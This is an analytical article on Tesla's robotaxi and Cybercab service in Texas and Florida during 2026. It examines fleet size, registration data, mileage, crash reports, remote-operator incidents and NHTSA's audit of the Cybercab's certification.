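Later in the call, however, Musk said that much of what limited wider deployment was "convenience issues", meaning overcautious cars that got stuck. He said some kept circling the block because construction had closed a road on their route. He also described a dozen or more robotaxis waiting in a left-turn lane in Austin behind a bus that a Waymo had hit. If he remembered the number correctly, that was a quarter or more of Tesla's Austin fleet.

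Electrek argued that these convenience issues were really safety constraints. The argument has some merit, since a car blocking a junction or stopped near a railway crossing can endanger other people. Elluswamy also connected the two kinds of problem, saying Tesla was working on rare safety problems and blocked intersections at the same time.

Investors had asked why Tesla did not put thousands of monitored cars on the road to finish its validation sooner. Elluswamy replied that Tesla was enlarging its fleet of test cars and also collecting data from customers, who would soon have driven 10 billion miles on FSD. When a driver or tester intervenes, Tesla simulates what the car would have done otherwise. This method is reasonable and might explain why Tesla could let its monitored taxi fleet shrink. But when a Wells Fargo analyst asked for the miles per intervention and per accident, Elluswamy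 said only that Tesla tracked those metrics, so outsiders could not tell how close the cars were to whatever standard Tesla had set.

Regulation is a poor explanation for the small Texas fleet, because Texas set no limit on the number of cars and had to approve every complete application. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* blamed regulatory restrictions for holding back Musk's plans, and ranked Tesla fifth among robotaxi companies, behind Waymo and three Chinese firms. California has stricter rules, but state officials there told Bloomberg that Tesla had not taken the steps needed to offer driverless rides.

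Critics mostly accepted that caution was sensible but attacked the gap between the service and Musk's promises. Garrett Nelson of CFRA told Bloomberg that a few dozen cars after almost a year was "well short of even our very bearish outlook". Lambert, Electrek's editor, had expected about 100 unsupervised cars by the end of 2025 and recalled that Tesla investors found this absurdly pessimistic. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law who specialises in autonomous technology, predicted that Tesla would rely on "crutches" for some time. He said he wanted Waymo to have competition, but "Tesla just hasn't shown that."

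In May, Electrek argued that Tesla was withdrawing cars because more driving would mean more crashes. It cited the fourfold crash rate and attributed it to unsupervised cars, but every crash behind that figure had happened with a safety monitor aboard. On the matched counts, the unsupervised fleet had grown, so Tesla was not withdrawing driverless cars.

### A larger area in Austin

On 3 June Tesla announced that unsupervised cars now served the "entire Austin Metro area". They had previously operated only in a small part of south Austin, while cars with monitors covered the rest. Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026) objected that about 14 active cars could hardly serve "potentially thousands of square miles".

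The area was probably much smaller than that. Elluswamy said the change opened the whole Austin geofence to driverless cars, and in April the geofence covered 244 square miles. Fourteen cars would still have had about 17 square miles each. But Tesla already served most of the new territory, so the main change was that a customer in north Austin might now get a car with no monitor in it.

Customers still had trouble getting any car. A Bloomberg reporter who tested the service around that time found waits of up to 30 minutes and periods when the app accepted no bookings, according to Insurance Journal. One car arrived at a Tesla showroom displaying an error message and would not start the trip. Another dropped the reporter in an alley, where it briefly blocked a truck. Ten rides are a small sample, but the waits are what you would expect from so few cars.

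### Florida, and two counts that disagreed

Tesla opened its first service outside Texas and California in Miami on 3 July, according to Alvarez's *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Miami* (2026). Tampa and Orlando followed on 20 July. In Tampa the cars served downtown and several surrounding neighbourhoods, including Ybor City, but not the airport or most suburbs, according to Tampa Bay Business & Wealth's *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Tampa* (2026). Tesla again gave no fleet size, and the Texas register does not cover Florida.

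ClubAlfa reported that Elluswamy confirmed there were no safety staff in the Tampa and Orlando cars. In *Tesla adds Robotaxi in Tampa and Orlando as Austin stalls*, Electrek had expected monitors in these cars because Tesla's launches outside Austin that year had typically included one, but videos from Dallas and Houston had shown empty front seats.

Electrek's claim about the timing was better supported. Tesla announced the two cities two days before an earnings report. It had opened Dallas and Houston four days before an earlier report, and started rides without monitors in January six days before another. Three times in seven months is hard to explain as coincidence, although the Miami launch and the June expansion in Austin came at other times. The pattern suggests Tesla chose some dates with investors in mind, but that doesn't mean the services weren't real.

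The article mainly argued that Tesla was adding cities while its Austin fleet was not growing. It cited 17 active unsupervised cars in Austin, "down from a peak of roughly 25 in late April", and about 21 in the whole network. The 25 was again the cumulative figure, and this time it also included Dallas and Houston. Compared with the 14 active cars in late May, 17 is a small increase.

Meanwhile, the official count rose from 42 on 28 May to 59 on 9 June and then to 69, according to Axios. Basenor's *Tesla Registers 58 More Model Ys for Texas Robotaxi Fleet* reported that Tesla registered the 58 cars on 15 July, which took the total from 117 to 175. Waymo had 642 by then. Tesla's registered fleet had quadrupled in seven weeks, while the tracker's count of active cars had barely changed.

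Both could have been right if Tesla was registering cars well before it used them, and registering 58 in one day looks like preparation. But the tracker was also missing cars. In August, McKanna revised its count from 28 in six markets to 54 in Austin alone. The Next Web did not report when the site's figures had begun to lag, so July's figure of 17 may already have been too low, and the stall Electrek described may have been partly due to missing data.

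The revised data also showed the Austin service running without monitors. Some of the increase came from relabelled cars, so the number of driverless cars grew faster than the fleet. The corrected count of 54 was still less than a third of the 175 cars registered in Texas a month earlier. The others were in Dallas and Houston, waiting to enter service, or driving in Austin unreported.

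## September to December 2026: the Cybercab and a much larger registered fleet

Until September 2026, every Tesla that carried the public in Austin was a Model Y. The Cybercab is a two-seat car built only for driverless use, with no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or rear window. Its doors have no handles and open and close by themselves. Tesla says it chose two seats because cars cover more than 90 per cent of their miles with no more than two people aboard. Larger groups still get a Model Y.

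The Texas Tribune reported that Tesla sent dozens of gold-coloured Cybercabs onto Austin's streets on Thursday 3 September, and that its shares rose more than 5 per cent that day. Executives spoke for about 15 minutes at an invitation-only launch event, which Musk did not attend. Paid public rides appear to have begun the next day. By then, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's safety certification of the car.

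The Cybercab has no driver's seat, so Tesla can't put an employee there as a fallback, as it did in a Model Y on several of David Moss's rides in January. The Austin Fire Department said the lack of driving controls could also make a stalled Cybercab harder to move out of the street, and it trained firefighters to move one using the touchscreen.

Early riders liked the driving more than the service. A reporter for The Verge who spent an hour in Cybercabs called the ride "welcomely smooth" but criticised long waits, awkward drop-off spots and hesitant driving. CNBC reported complaints about waits, drop-offs in the wrong place and trouble with the doors. One early trip that should have taken 10 minutes took 70. Apart from the doors, a Bloomberg reporter had much the same problems with the Model Ys around the start of June, so they probably came more from the software and the size of the fleet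 than from the new car.

### The Texas register

Tesla had registered 175 cars for driverless operation in Texas by mid-July. The total had more than doubled by the Cybercab launch, and it then more than quadrupled in the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Registered in Texas | Model Ys | Cybercabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | About 420 | About 375 | 45 |
| 22 September | 476 | 409 | 67 |
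| 21 October | 811 | 362 | 449 |
| 10 November | 1,302 | Not given | Not given |
| 4 December | 1,958 | 734 | 1,224 |

Cybercabs made up about three-quarters of the cars added after early September. The number of Model Ys fell by 47 between 22 September and 21 October, so Tesla was also removing cars from the register, which can go down, unlike the volunteers' cumulative count. The register also changes in jumps, which are a poor guide to how many cars were on the road that day. On 17 November, for example, Tesla listed 200 Cybercabs at once.

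Tesla passed Waymo on the register on 10 November, by 1,302 cars to 1,297. Waymo's Texas total had more than doubled since July, when it was 642. Tesla's national fleet was still much smaller than Waymo's. Almost all of Tesla's driverless cars were in Texas, whereas Waymo had more than 4,000 across the country by early September, with about a third of them in the state.

### The reported collapse to eight cars

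On 22 September, Electrek reported that Tesla's active fleet in Austin had fallen to eight cars, about as many as at the launch in June 2025. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) summed up the period as "Fifteen months of promises, and no net growth." The number of different cars reported carrying riders in Austin had been between 20 and 40 for most of the year, jumped above 100 in early September, and then dropped within three weeks.

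Lambert compared the eight cars with the 476 that Tesla had on the Texas register, the 265 of those that volunteers had matched to licence plates on the road, and the 179 that volunteers had seen in the previous 30 days. Lambert argued that Tesla's supporters were wrong to treat the register as a fleet, since "a registration is a VIN in a database, not a car giving rides" (a VIN is a vehicle identification number).

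That criticism is fair, but the four numbers measure different things. The 476 cars were spread over Texas, while the eight were in Austin. The 179 were cars that anyone had seen in a month, and the eight were cars that someone had reported carrying a passenger in a week. A Cybercab that drove past a volunteer every day with a rider aboard would count towards the 179 but might never be counted among the eight.

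Robotaxi Tracker normally counts a car as carrying passengers only after someone rides in it and logs the trip, choosing the licence plate from a list of cars already on the site. Volunteers had not yet matched 211 of the 476 registered cars to a plate, so passengers in those cars could not log their trips until someone added the car. The site had introduced automatic logging by August, but this still missed trips by riders who didn't use it.

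The number of people reporting had almost certainly changed. Tesla had invited supporters and influencers to the launch, and Lambert wrote that they posted far fewer videos once they left the city. Changes in the number of people reporting would make the count rise and fall even if the number of cars stayed the same. Lambert took the lack of videos as further evidence that the service was shrinking, but it is also a good reason to distrust the count.

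By a rough calculation, the count of eight cars fits a tiny fleet or a lack of reports equally well. The mid-year forum post counted 342 unsupervised rides in 90 days, or about 27 a week. If riders took those rides at random in a fleet of 28 cars, an average week would include about 17 different cars, which matches the number Electrek gave for Austin in July. In September, 27 logged rides in a fleet of eight cars would produce a count of about eight, but so would eight or nine logged rides in a fleet of 200.

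### What the mileage implies

Tesla's mileage is one way to choose between them, because it does not depend on volunteers. At the launch event on 3 September, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 1 million miles without a monitor. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) called this a sharp increase on the previous update six weeks earlier. Tesla had reported 380,000 miles in that update, on its July earnings call (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By about 21 October the total was 3.3 million.

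The cars therefore drove about 2.3 million miles in 48 days, or about 48,000 a day. That would take 240 cars at 200 miles per car per day, or 480 cars at 100 miles. Waymo's figures suggest that 100 to 200 miles a day is reasonable. Waymo had 3,500 cars in June, according to Axios, and averaged 3.90 million miles a week that quarter, or about 160 miles per car per day. A Cybercab can also go roughly 290 miles on one charge.

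However, the average covers seven weeks, and Lambert's claim was about one of them. If most of the growth came in October, far fewer cars could have been on the road in September. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla said unsupervised mileage was growing at a double-digit rate every week, so more of the miles must have come in the later weeks.

Later figures allow an estimate of the week in question. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reported in late October that Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a monitor in their best week, including 438,000 in Austin. That was the week ending 18 October. The machine-written Chinese news brief *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (DoNews, 2026) gives the total on that date as 4.99 million kilometres, or 3.1 million miles. It includes California among the places covered, probably by mistake, because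 the total fits the unsupervised series and the Bay Area cars all had an employee aboard.

Suppose weekly mileage grew by a constant factor, g, to reach 558,000 in the best week. The total for the roughly six and a half weeks from 3 September to 18 October is then 558,000 × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …). Setting this equal to the 2.1 million miles driven in that period gives a g of about 1.26, or growth of 26 per cent a week. Mileage in Austin rose 30 per cent in the final week, so the estimate is plausible. On this basis, the cars drove about 240,000 miles in the week before Lambert's article, or 34,000 a day.

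| Period | Unsupervised miles a day | Cars needed at 200 miles a day | Cars needed at 100 miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September to 21 October, average | 48,000 | 240 | 480 |
| Week to 22 September, estimated | 34,000 | 170 | 340 |
| Week to 18 October | 80,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Early December | 230,000 | 1,150 | 2,300 |

These figures include every city where Tesla ran cars without monitors, and in September Tesla did not publish a breakdown by city. In mid-October, 78 per cent of the miles were in Austin. If the share was the same a month earlier, Austin needed between about 130 and 270 cars. If only half the miles were in Austin, it needed about 85 to 170, which is still at least ten times Lambert's figure.

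The fleet may not have grown steadily, and Lambert was describing a spike followed by a collapse. If the fleet had fallen to eight cars for a week, they would have covered about 11,000 miles at 200 miles a day each. To reach 3.1 million miles by 18 October, the fleet would then have had to drive over 300,000 miles a week both just before and just after the collapse. The earlier surge alone would have required more than 200 cars at 200 miles a day each. The totals therefore do not strictly rule out a brief collapse, but the fleet would have had to be much larger beforehand than the tracker had found, and to recover within days.

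A more serious limit is that all of this mileage comes from Tesla's weekly safety report, which Robotaxi Tracker republishes and can't check. But if the whole Austin fleet had been eight cars, each driving 200 miles a day, Tesla would have had to overstate its mileage there about 17-fold. The earlier figures also roughly match what volunteers saw. Between the July call and 3 September the cars drove about 14,000 miles a day, enough for 70 to 145 cars, and McKanna's revised count for August was 54 in Austin alone. Lambert accepted the October figures for Austin, with some caveats.

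Electrek was therefore very probably wrong to conclude that the fleet had collapsed and that it had not grown in fifteen months. The fleet may have shrunk somewhat after the launch, since Tesla had a reason to put every available car on the road for the launch itself. Lambert's warning about the register was better founded, because a working fleet of 170 to 340 cars across all six cities would be well short of the 476 registered in Texas, even with the Florida cars included.

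### New cities and round-the-clock service

Registered cars entered service more quickly in October. That month, Tesla disclosed that more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. If that figure dates from around the 21 October count, about two-thirds of the registered Cybercabs were already in use.

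Other cities got far fewer cars. Tesla had only 34 in Houston when it enlarged its service area there in late October. It drew the new boundary in the shape of a rocket, which *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) compares to Tesla's phallic Austin map of 2025.

In November Tesla opened the service in Fort Worth and San Antonio, bringing the number of cities without monitors to eight. On 12 November it began running cars 24 hours a day in all eight. The October hours had been 6 a.m. to midnight, so each car could now spend up to a third more time on the road, though demand overnight is presumably low. Cybercab rides began in Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla planned to introduce them in Miami on 10 December.

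At the start of December Tesla expanded the Austin service area by 56 per cent, to 689 square miles. Nearly all the new territory was to the north, including Round Rock and the edges of Leander and Georgetown. IT之家 noted that enthusiasts had recently found places within the area where they could not get a ride, so the actual coverage is smaller than the map shows.

### Ten million miles

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla gave no details and the total might include supervised rides or testing on public roads before paid rides began. A news flash in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), attributes the same total to Tesla and calls the miles "driverless", but doesn't make clear whether a monitor was in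 the car.

The mileage figures support the narrower reading. IT之家 reported that the fleet was by then driving about 230,400 miles a day, nearly three times its pace six weeks earlier. That rate is 2.9 times the roughly 80,000 miles a day the cars drove in the week to 18 October, so it seems to continue the unsupervised series. If daily mileage rose steadily between the two dates, the cars added about 7 million miles to the 3.1 million they had already driven, for a total of about 10.1 million without any supervised miles.

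The 10 million miles probably exclude supervised ones. By July customers had already travelled more than 2 million miles with an employee aboard. Adding those would put the December total above 12 million, and Tesla would probably have announced that larger number if it could. The figures don't match closely enough to rule out a small amount of driverless testing in the total. It is also unclear how many of the miles were driven with a passenger aboard, since cars on their way to a pick-up have no monitor either. Every figure in the calculation comes from Tesla, so their agreement helps to establish what the 10 million includes but cannot confirm that the cars drove that far.

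To cover 230,400 miles a day, Tesla would have needed about 1,450 cars if each drove as far as a Waymo. Kothari cited Robotaxi Tracker for a fleet of more than 1,300, which would mean up to about 177 miles per car per day. That is high but possible with round-the-clock service, and the tracker may have missed some cars. If the 1,300 includes retired cars or the Bay Area service, either the cars without monitors drove even farther each day or the tracker missed more of them.

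Daily unsupervised miles per car registered in Texas rose from about 71 in late September to 98 in mid-October and 118 in early December. All three figures are too high, because the mileage total includes the Florida cars, which are not on the Texas register. But those cars were probably a small part of the fleet, and the trend suggests that Tesla was using a larger share of its registered cars, driving each one farther per day, or both.

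The difference between a registered car and a working one also matters for Musk's pay. The package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of 1 million robotaxis "in operation", as Kothari describes it. The number of cars on the register in December is about 0.2 per cent of that target.

### The comparison with Waymo

In late October a chart from Robotaxi Tracker circulated on X, showing that Tesla had overtaken Waymo in weekly driverless miles in Austin, 438,000 to 406,000. Jason Scharf, who posted it, wrote that "the battle for Autonomous Austin might already be over." Musk replied that it "was never a real contest."

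Lambert objected that the two numbers covered different periods. Tesla's was for its best week so far, which ended on 18 October, while Waymo's was a weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. If Waymo's driving in Austin had grown by at least 8 per cent since then, Waymo was still ahead.

Waymo was clearly ahead nationally. It drove seven times as far in an average spring week as Tesla did in its best week of the autumn, and Waymo's Phoenix, Bay Area and Los Angeles services each covered more miles than Tesla's whole driverless network.

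| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, early September | More than 200 | More than 4,000 |
| Cities, early September | 6 | 14 |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (week to 18 October) | 3.90 million (average, April to June) |
| Total driverless miles | 3.1 million (to 18 October) | 271.3 million (2020 to June 2026) |

Waymo also said in October that it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla reported only miles in its September and December announcements. By Waymo's figures, its cars drive a little under eight miles per paid ride, including empty miles between customers. At that rate, Tesla's best week in October would amount to about 70,000 rides. The real number could be quite different, because Tesla's trips may be longer or shorter and its cars may spend more time empty.

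By early December Tesla was driving about 1.6 million miles a week, which cut Waymo's lead from sevenfold to about 2.4-fold based on Waymo's spring mileage. The actual lead was almost certainly larger, because Waymo's fleet grew from 3,500 cars in June to more than 4,000 by September. In total, Waymo had driven at least 27 times as many miles as Tesla.

Kothari thought Tesla's early growth looked substantially faster than Waymo's, because Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles and Tesla had been running its taxi service for less than 18 months. This comparison unfairly favors Tesla, because Waymo's ten years include most of the development of its technology, while Tesla's 18 months leave out the earlier work on its software, which it had been testing with customers since 2020. Tesla's growth since September is still impressive, from 1 million miles to 10 million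 in three months.

Musk's claim about Austin was premature in October but may have become true since. If Austin still accounted for 78 per cent of Tesla's driverless miles in December, Tesla's cars there were covering about 1.25 million miles a week, three times Waymo's spring average. Austin's share had probably fallen as Tesla added cars in Dallas and opened new cities. Even at 55 per cent, Tesla would be ahead unless Waymo had more than doubled its mileage in Austin. If Waymo keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish figures around the end of March 2027 that could settle the question.

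## Crashes and investigations after the safety monitors left

Tesla reported no Austin crashes for February 2026 and two for March. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reprints both reports. One Model Y was waiting to turn left at a flashing yellow arrow when the car behind drove into it. A truck hit the other from behind at a stop sign. Both Teslas had a safety monitor aboard, and the reports list only property damage. They give only the month of each crash, so either may have happened after Jalopnik published its article on 13 March.

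Motorhead (2026) analyzed NHTSA's data in the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and found that crashes of driverless cars first appear in May. The cars without monitors therefore had no reported crashes in the weeks when their number supposedly halved. This supports Musk's claim in April that there had been no accidents so far, at least for those cars, but there were few of them and they had not driven far.

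Tesla could still report a February crash. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla in October 2025 that it was auditing the company's crash reporting because many reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with safety monitors present by the end of September 2026, two more than Tesla had reported for the period to March. One of the two is probably an April collision with a pickup truck, since Tesla filed a monthly report of it in May, according to a copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The date of the other is unclear.

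### What the released descriptions showed

On 15 May 2026, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reported that Tesla had filed new versions of all its crash reports with the descriptions unredacted. Tesla had probably changed its policy a month or two earlier. Platform Aeronaut has an updated report of a January crash. Tesla appears to have submitted the update in March, with a note that it only removes confidential information. Tesla's report of the March crash at the yellow arrow has no such note, so its description was probably public from the start.

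Tesla had argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the reports to judge its progress. In the event, the descriptions improved its reputation, as even Electrek acknowledged after criticising the redactions for months. This is how the 17 crashes with monitors compare with the first six without, which happened in May and June 2026:

| What happened | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
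|---|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 | 4 |
| The software drove into an object or parked vehicle | 6 | 1 |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 1 |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 6 |

Electrek correctly concluded that most of the 17 crashes were not the automated system's fault. The software drove into something in only six of them. Other road users ran into the Tesla in eight, just under half, so Electrek's later statement that inattentive human drivers caused most of the crashes is a slight overstatement.

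In six of the 14 crashes behind the fourfold claim, another road user ran into the Tesla. In another six, the Tesla hit something while its software was driving. These details do not change the ratio, because Tesla's benchmark for human drivers also counts crashes regardless of fault.

In the six crashes where the software was to blame, the car usually hit something small or close by. Cars drove into a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, and scraped a parked tow truck with a mirror. Cars also hit an electrical pole and a kerb while reversing. In the sixth crash, uneven pavement punctured a tyre, which then struck a kerb as the car pulled over. Electrek suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped, though nobody has tested this.

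The collision with a chain is the most telling of these crashes because it happened again. In May 2026, a Model Y without a monitor hit a thin metal chain at 5 mph while turning into a parking lot in Dallas. The Austin car had done the same at 6 mph eight months earlier. Both collisions were trivial, but they suggest that Tesla took a long time to fix a known weakness.

The previously redacted descriptions also show that the bus in January scraped a Tesla waiting at a red light, so the Tesla was not at fault. The person whose injury Tesla reported five months late was its own safety monitor, who "later reported pain" and sought a medical evaluation after an SUV hit the car from behind. The delay is harder to excuse because Tesla could more easily have learned of an injury to an employee than to a stranger, but the description does not include the date the monitor reported the pain.

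### Crashes under remote operators

In July 2025 a Tesla stopped at the side of an Austin street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Someone suffered a minor injury. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator who took over drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitors behind the wheel, but Tesla stated only that they were present, and on Austin's city streets they usually sat in the passenger seat.

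The first such crash without a monitor happened in Houston in May. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a Model Y that needed help to leave a dead-end street. The car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the remote operator tried to recover it. No one was injured.

By the end of September, Motorhead had found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since public rides without monitors began in January. In four of the five, the operator took over after the car had stopped or could not continue. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox since 2021 described a remote operator driving.

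Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in them ended that way is true by definition. Tesla does not publish the total number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a crash.

Remote driving still seems relatively risky. Operators were driving in five of Tesla's 43 reported crashes, or 12 per cent, but at speeds of 10 mph or less they must have driven a far smaller share of the miles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since they take over in difficult places where the software has already failed.

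Tesla defends remote driving as a quick way to move a badly placed car, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The 10 mph limit on remote driving seems to have kept the damage small, at least in the three crashes with published speeds. Waymo has a narrower tool, which lets staff prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo told Senator Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

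Motorhead argued that the five crashes cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 automation, but conceded that they do not rule it out. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. A car that stops and waits for an operator may have met this requirement, even if it could not finish the trip alone. Motorhead also objected to Tesla reporting its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. NHTSA's reporting rule may explain this, because it counts a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds before the impact.

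NHTSA's form has a field for the type of driver or operator, but Tesla's entries are unreliable for counting crashes with and without monitors unless they are checked against the description. In two of the five reports Tesla did not mark a remote operator, and in the January one it apparently entered "None" even though a monitor was in the car.

### The claim of "zero notable incidents"

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 July 2026, Elluswamy said the cars without monitors had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", Compton reported. Tesla had already told NHTSA about several crashes of those cars. Electrek described four of them two days before the call, and the complete count for May and June was six.

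"Notable" is not one of NHTSA's categories, so whether the claim is true depends on what Elluswamy meant by it:

- If he meant any reportable crash, the claim was false.
- If he meant a crash serious enough for a five-day report, it was probably false too. A car was towed from an Austin parking lot in June after an SUV reversed into it, and Tesla filed a five-day report.
- If he meant an injury, it appears to have been true. Motorhead lists no injury in a driverless crash until September.

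He could also have meant a serious crash that was Tesla's fault, in which case the claim was probably true as well. (The June report is inconsistent about fault. Its description has the Tesla coming to a stop, but its data field lists the car as "Backing".)

Even 380,000 miles without a crash would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash rates higher than about one per 127,000 miles. This estimate uses the rule of three. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. The upper limit on the crash rate after n miles without a crash is therefore about 3/n.

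Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. An average driver would have about a 19 per cent chance of covering 380,000 miles without a minor collision. Tesla's claim was compatible with a crash rate almost twice the human benchmark, and its cars would have needed to cover about 687,000 miles without a minor collision to show that they did better than human drivers.

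That comparison is also too favourable to Tesla if "notable" meant serious. The benchmark would then be something like Tesla's figure for major collisions, one per 699,000 miles, and an average driver would have a 58 per cent chance of avoiding one. Tesla would have needed about 2.1 million miles without a major collision to show that its cars were safer than that. It had still not driven that far in September, when it reported its first injury in a car without a monitor.

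The calculation also assumes that Tesla decided what counted as notable before it looked at its crash record. If it decided afterwards, the zero is even weaker evidence.

The reportable crashes give a better estimate of one crash every 63,000 miles (six in 380,000), with a 95 per cent interval from 29,000 to 173,000 miles. That is about the same as the one crash per 57,000 miles behind the fourfold claim, though the cars now had no monitors. Some of July's three crashes may also have happened before the call, which would make the rate higher.

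### Crash rates through September 2026

Motorhead counted 24 crashes involving cars without monitors by the end of September: three in each month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Those cars drove nearly 2 million miles over the same period. Motorhead wrote that robotaxi crashes had "surged" and that, as with owners' cars on FSD, the robotaxis' miles per collision had fallen.

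The number of crashes rose, but so did the mileage. Tesla's totals for 22 July and early September imply about 14,000 miles a day between those dates, so mileage can be estimated separately for each period.

| Period | Driverless miles (estimated) | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 500,000 | 9 | 56,000 | 29,000 to 121,000 |
| August | 450,000 | 9 | 50,000 | 26,000 to 109,000 |
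| September | 950,000 | 6 | 158,000 | 73,000 to 431,000 |
| Total | 1,900,000 | 24 | 79,000 | 53,000 to 124,000 |

August's crash rate per mile was no higher than in the months before it, and September's looks much lower. September had half the miles, so at a constant rate it should have had about 12 of the 24 crashes. The chance of six or fewer would be about 1 per cent. That is decent evidence of an improvement, but it is not conclusive, because September was singled out only after looking at all the months and Tesla may file more reports late.

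Lambert's method gives a ratio of 2.9 for the driverless cars (229,000 divided by 79,000), with an interval from 1.9 to 4.3. This is lower than the fourfold figure for the cars with monitors, but both figures are flawed because they compare crashes counted under different definitions.

Comparisons between robotaxis avoid some of that problem. The cars with monitors had crashed about once every 43,000 paid miles by mid-January, or perhaps once every 64,000 miles if empty trips are included. The driverless cars did no worse. This doesn't mean the monitors were useless, because by the summer Tesla had newer software and could choose where and when to send out the driverless cars. Waymo's crude rate in late 2025, one crash every 98,600 miles, is also within the interval for Tesla's driverless cars, so you can't tell from these numbers which company crashes less often, although Waymo's rate probably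 includes some minor crashes that companies no longer have to report.

Motorhead describes the September injury as requiring hospitalisation. It is almost certainly the one in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents. A Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, and one of them "alleged they sought medical care". Tesla reported it as a minor injury with hospitalisation, a category that can evidently include a visit to a doctor. Most people would not call this a crash, though a careful driver might have slowed down for the pothole.

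One injury in 1.9 million miles is too little data to estimate the injury rate with any precision. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one injury every 340,000 miles to one every 75 million.

These rates all depend on Tesla's own mileage totals and stop at the end of September. NHTSA publishes crash reports about a month after the period they cover, so its November release probably extends only to mid-October. Tesla says its cars had driven more than 10 million miles by 2 December. More than four-fifths of those miles came after September, and most of the crash reports for them were not yet public.

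### The eight Cybercab crashes

The November release also contained the first reports of Cybercab crashes. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) dates the release to 16 November. Three days later, Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the cars had been in eight crashes only two months after the driverless service launched. Most readers would assume that all eight happened in that service.

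Only four did, and in each the car was moving at no more than about 5 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The only two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard. Those tests matter for the safety of Tesla's employees and people nearby, but they do not show how the taxis behave with passengers.

Motorhead's total of 43 does not seem to include the two test crashes. The three injury crashes it lists are different ones: two from July 2025 with monitors aboard, and the Dallas pothole crash. Adding all eight Cybercab crashes to the 43 could count some twice, because Motorhead's driverless total probably already includes any that happened in passenger service in September.

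Tesla's published mileage combines the Cybercab with the Model Y, so there is no good way to calculate a crash rate for the Cybercab alone. Cybercabs had also been in service for only about six weeks by mid-October, and Tesla was adding hundreds of them to the Texas register during that time.

### The audit of the Cybercab's certification

NHTSA opened its audit of the Cybercab's legal certification on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the car into service. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), mentions no crash and contains no concerns about how well the software drives.

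Manufacturers certify their own cars, but may not do so if, using reasonable care, they have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab complies with all "applicable" Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The agency wants to know how far that claim depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

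On 10 September the agency followed up with a Special Order, a legal demand that requires Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it fails to answer fully and truthfully.

The Cybercab has no brake pedal, but the federal brake standard, as quoted in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), reads, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The order also includes questions about mirrors, about turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back, and about whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing such controls afterwards might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

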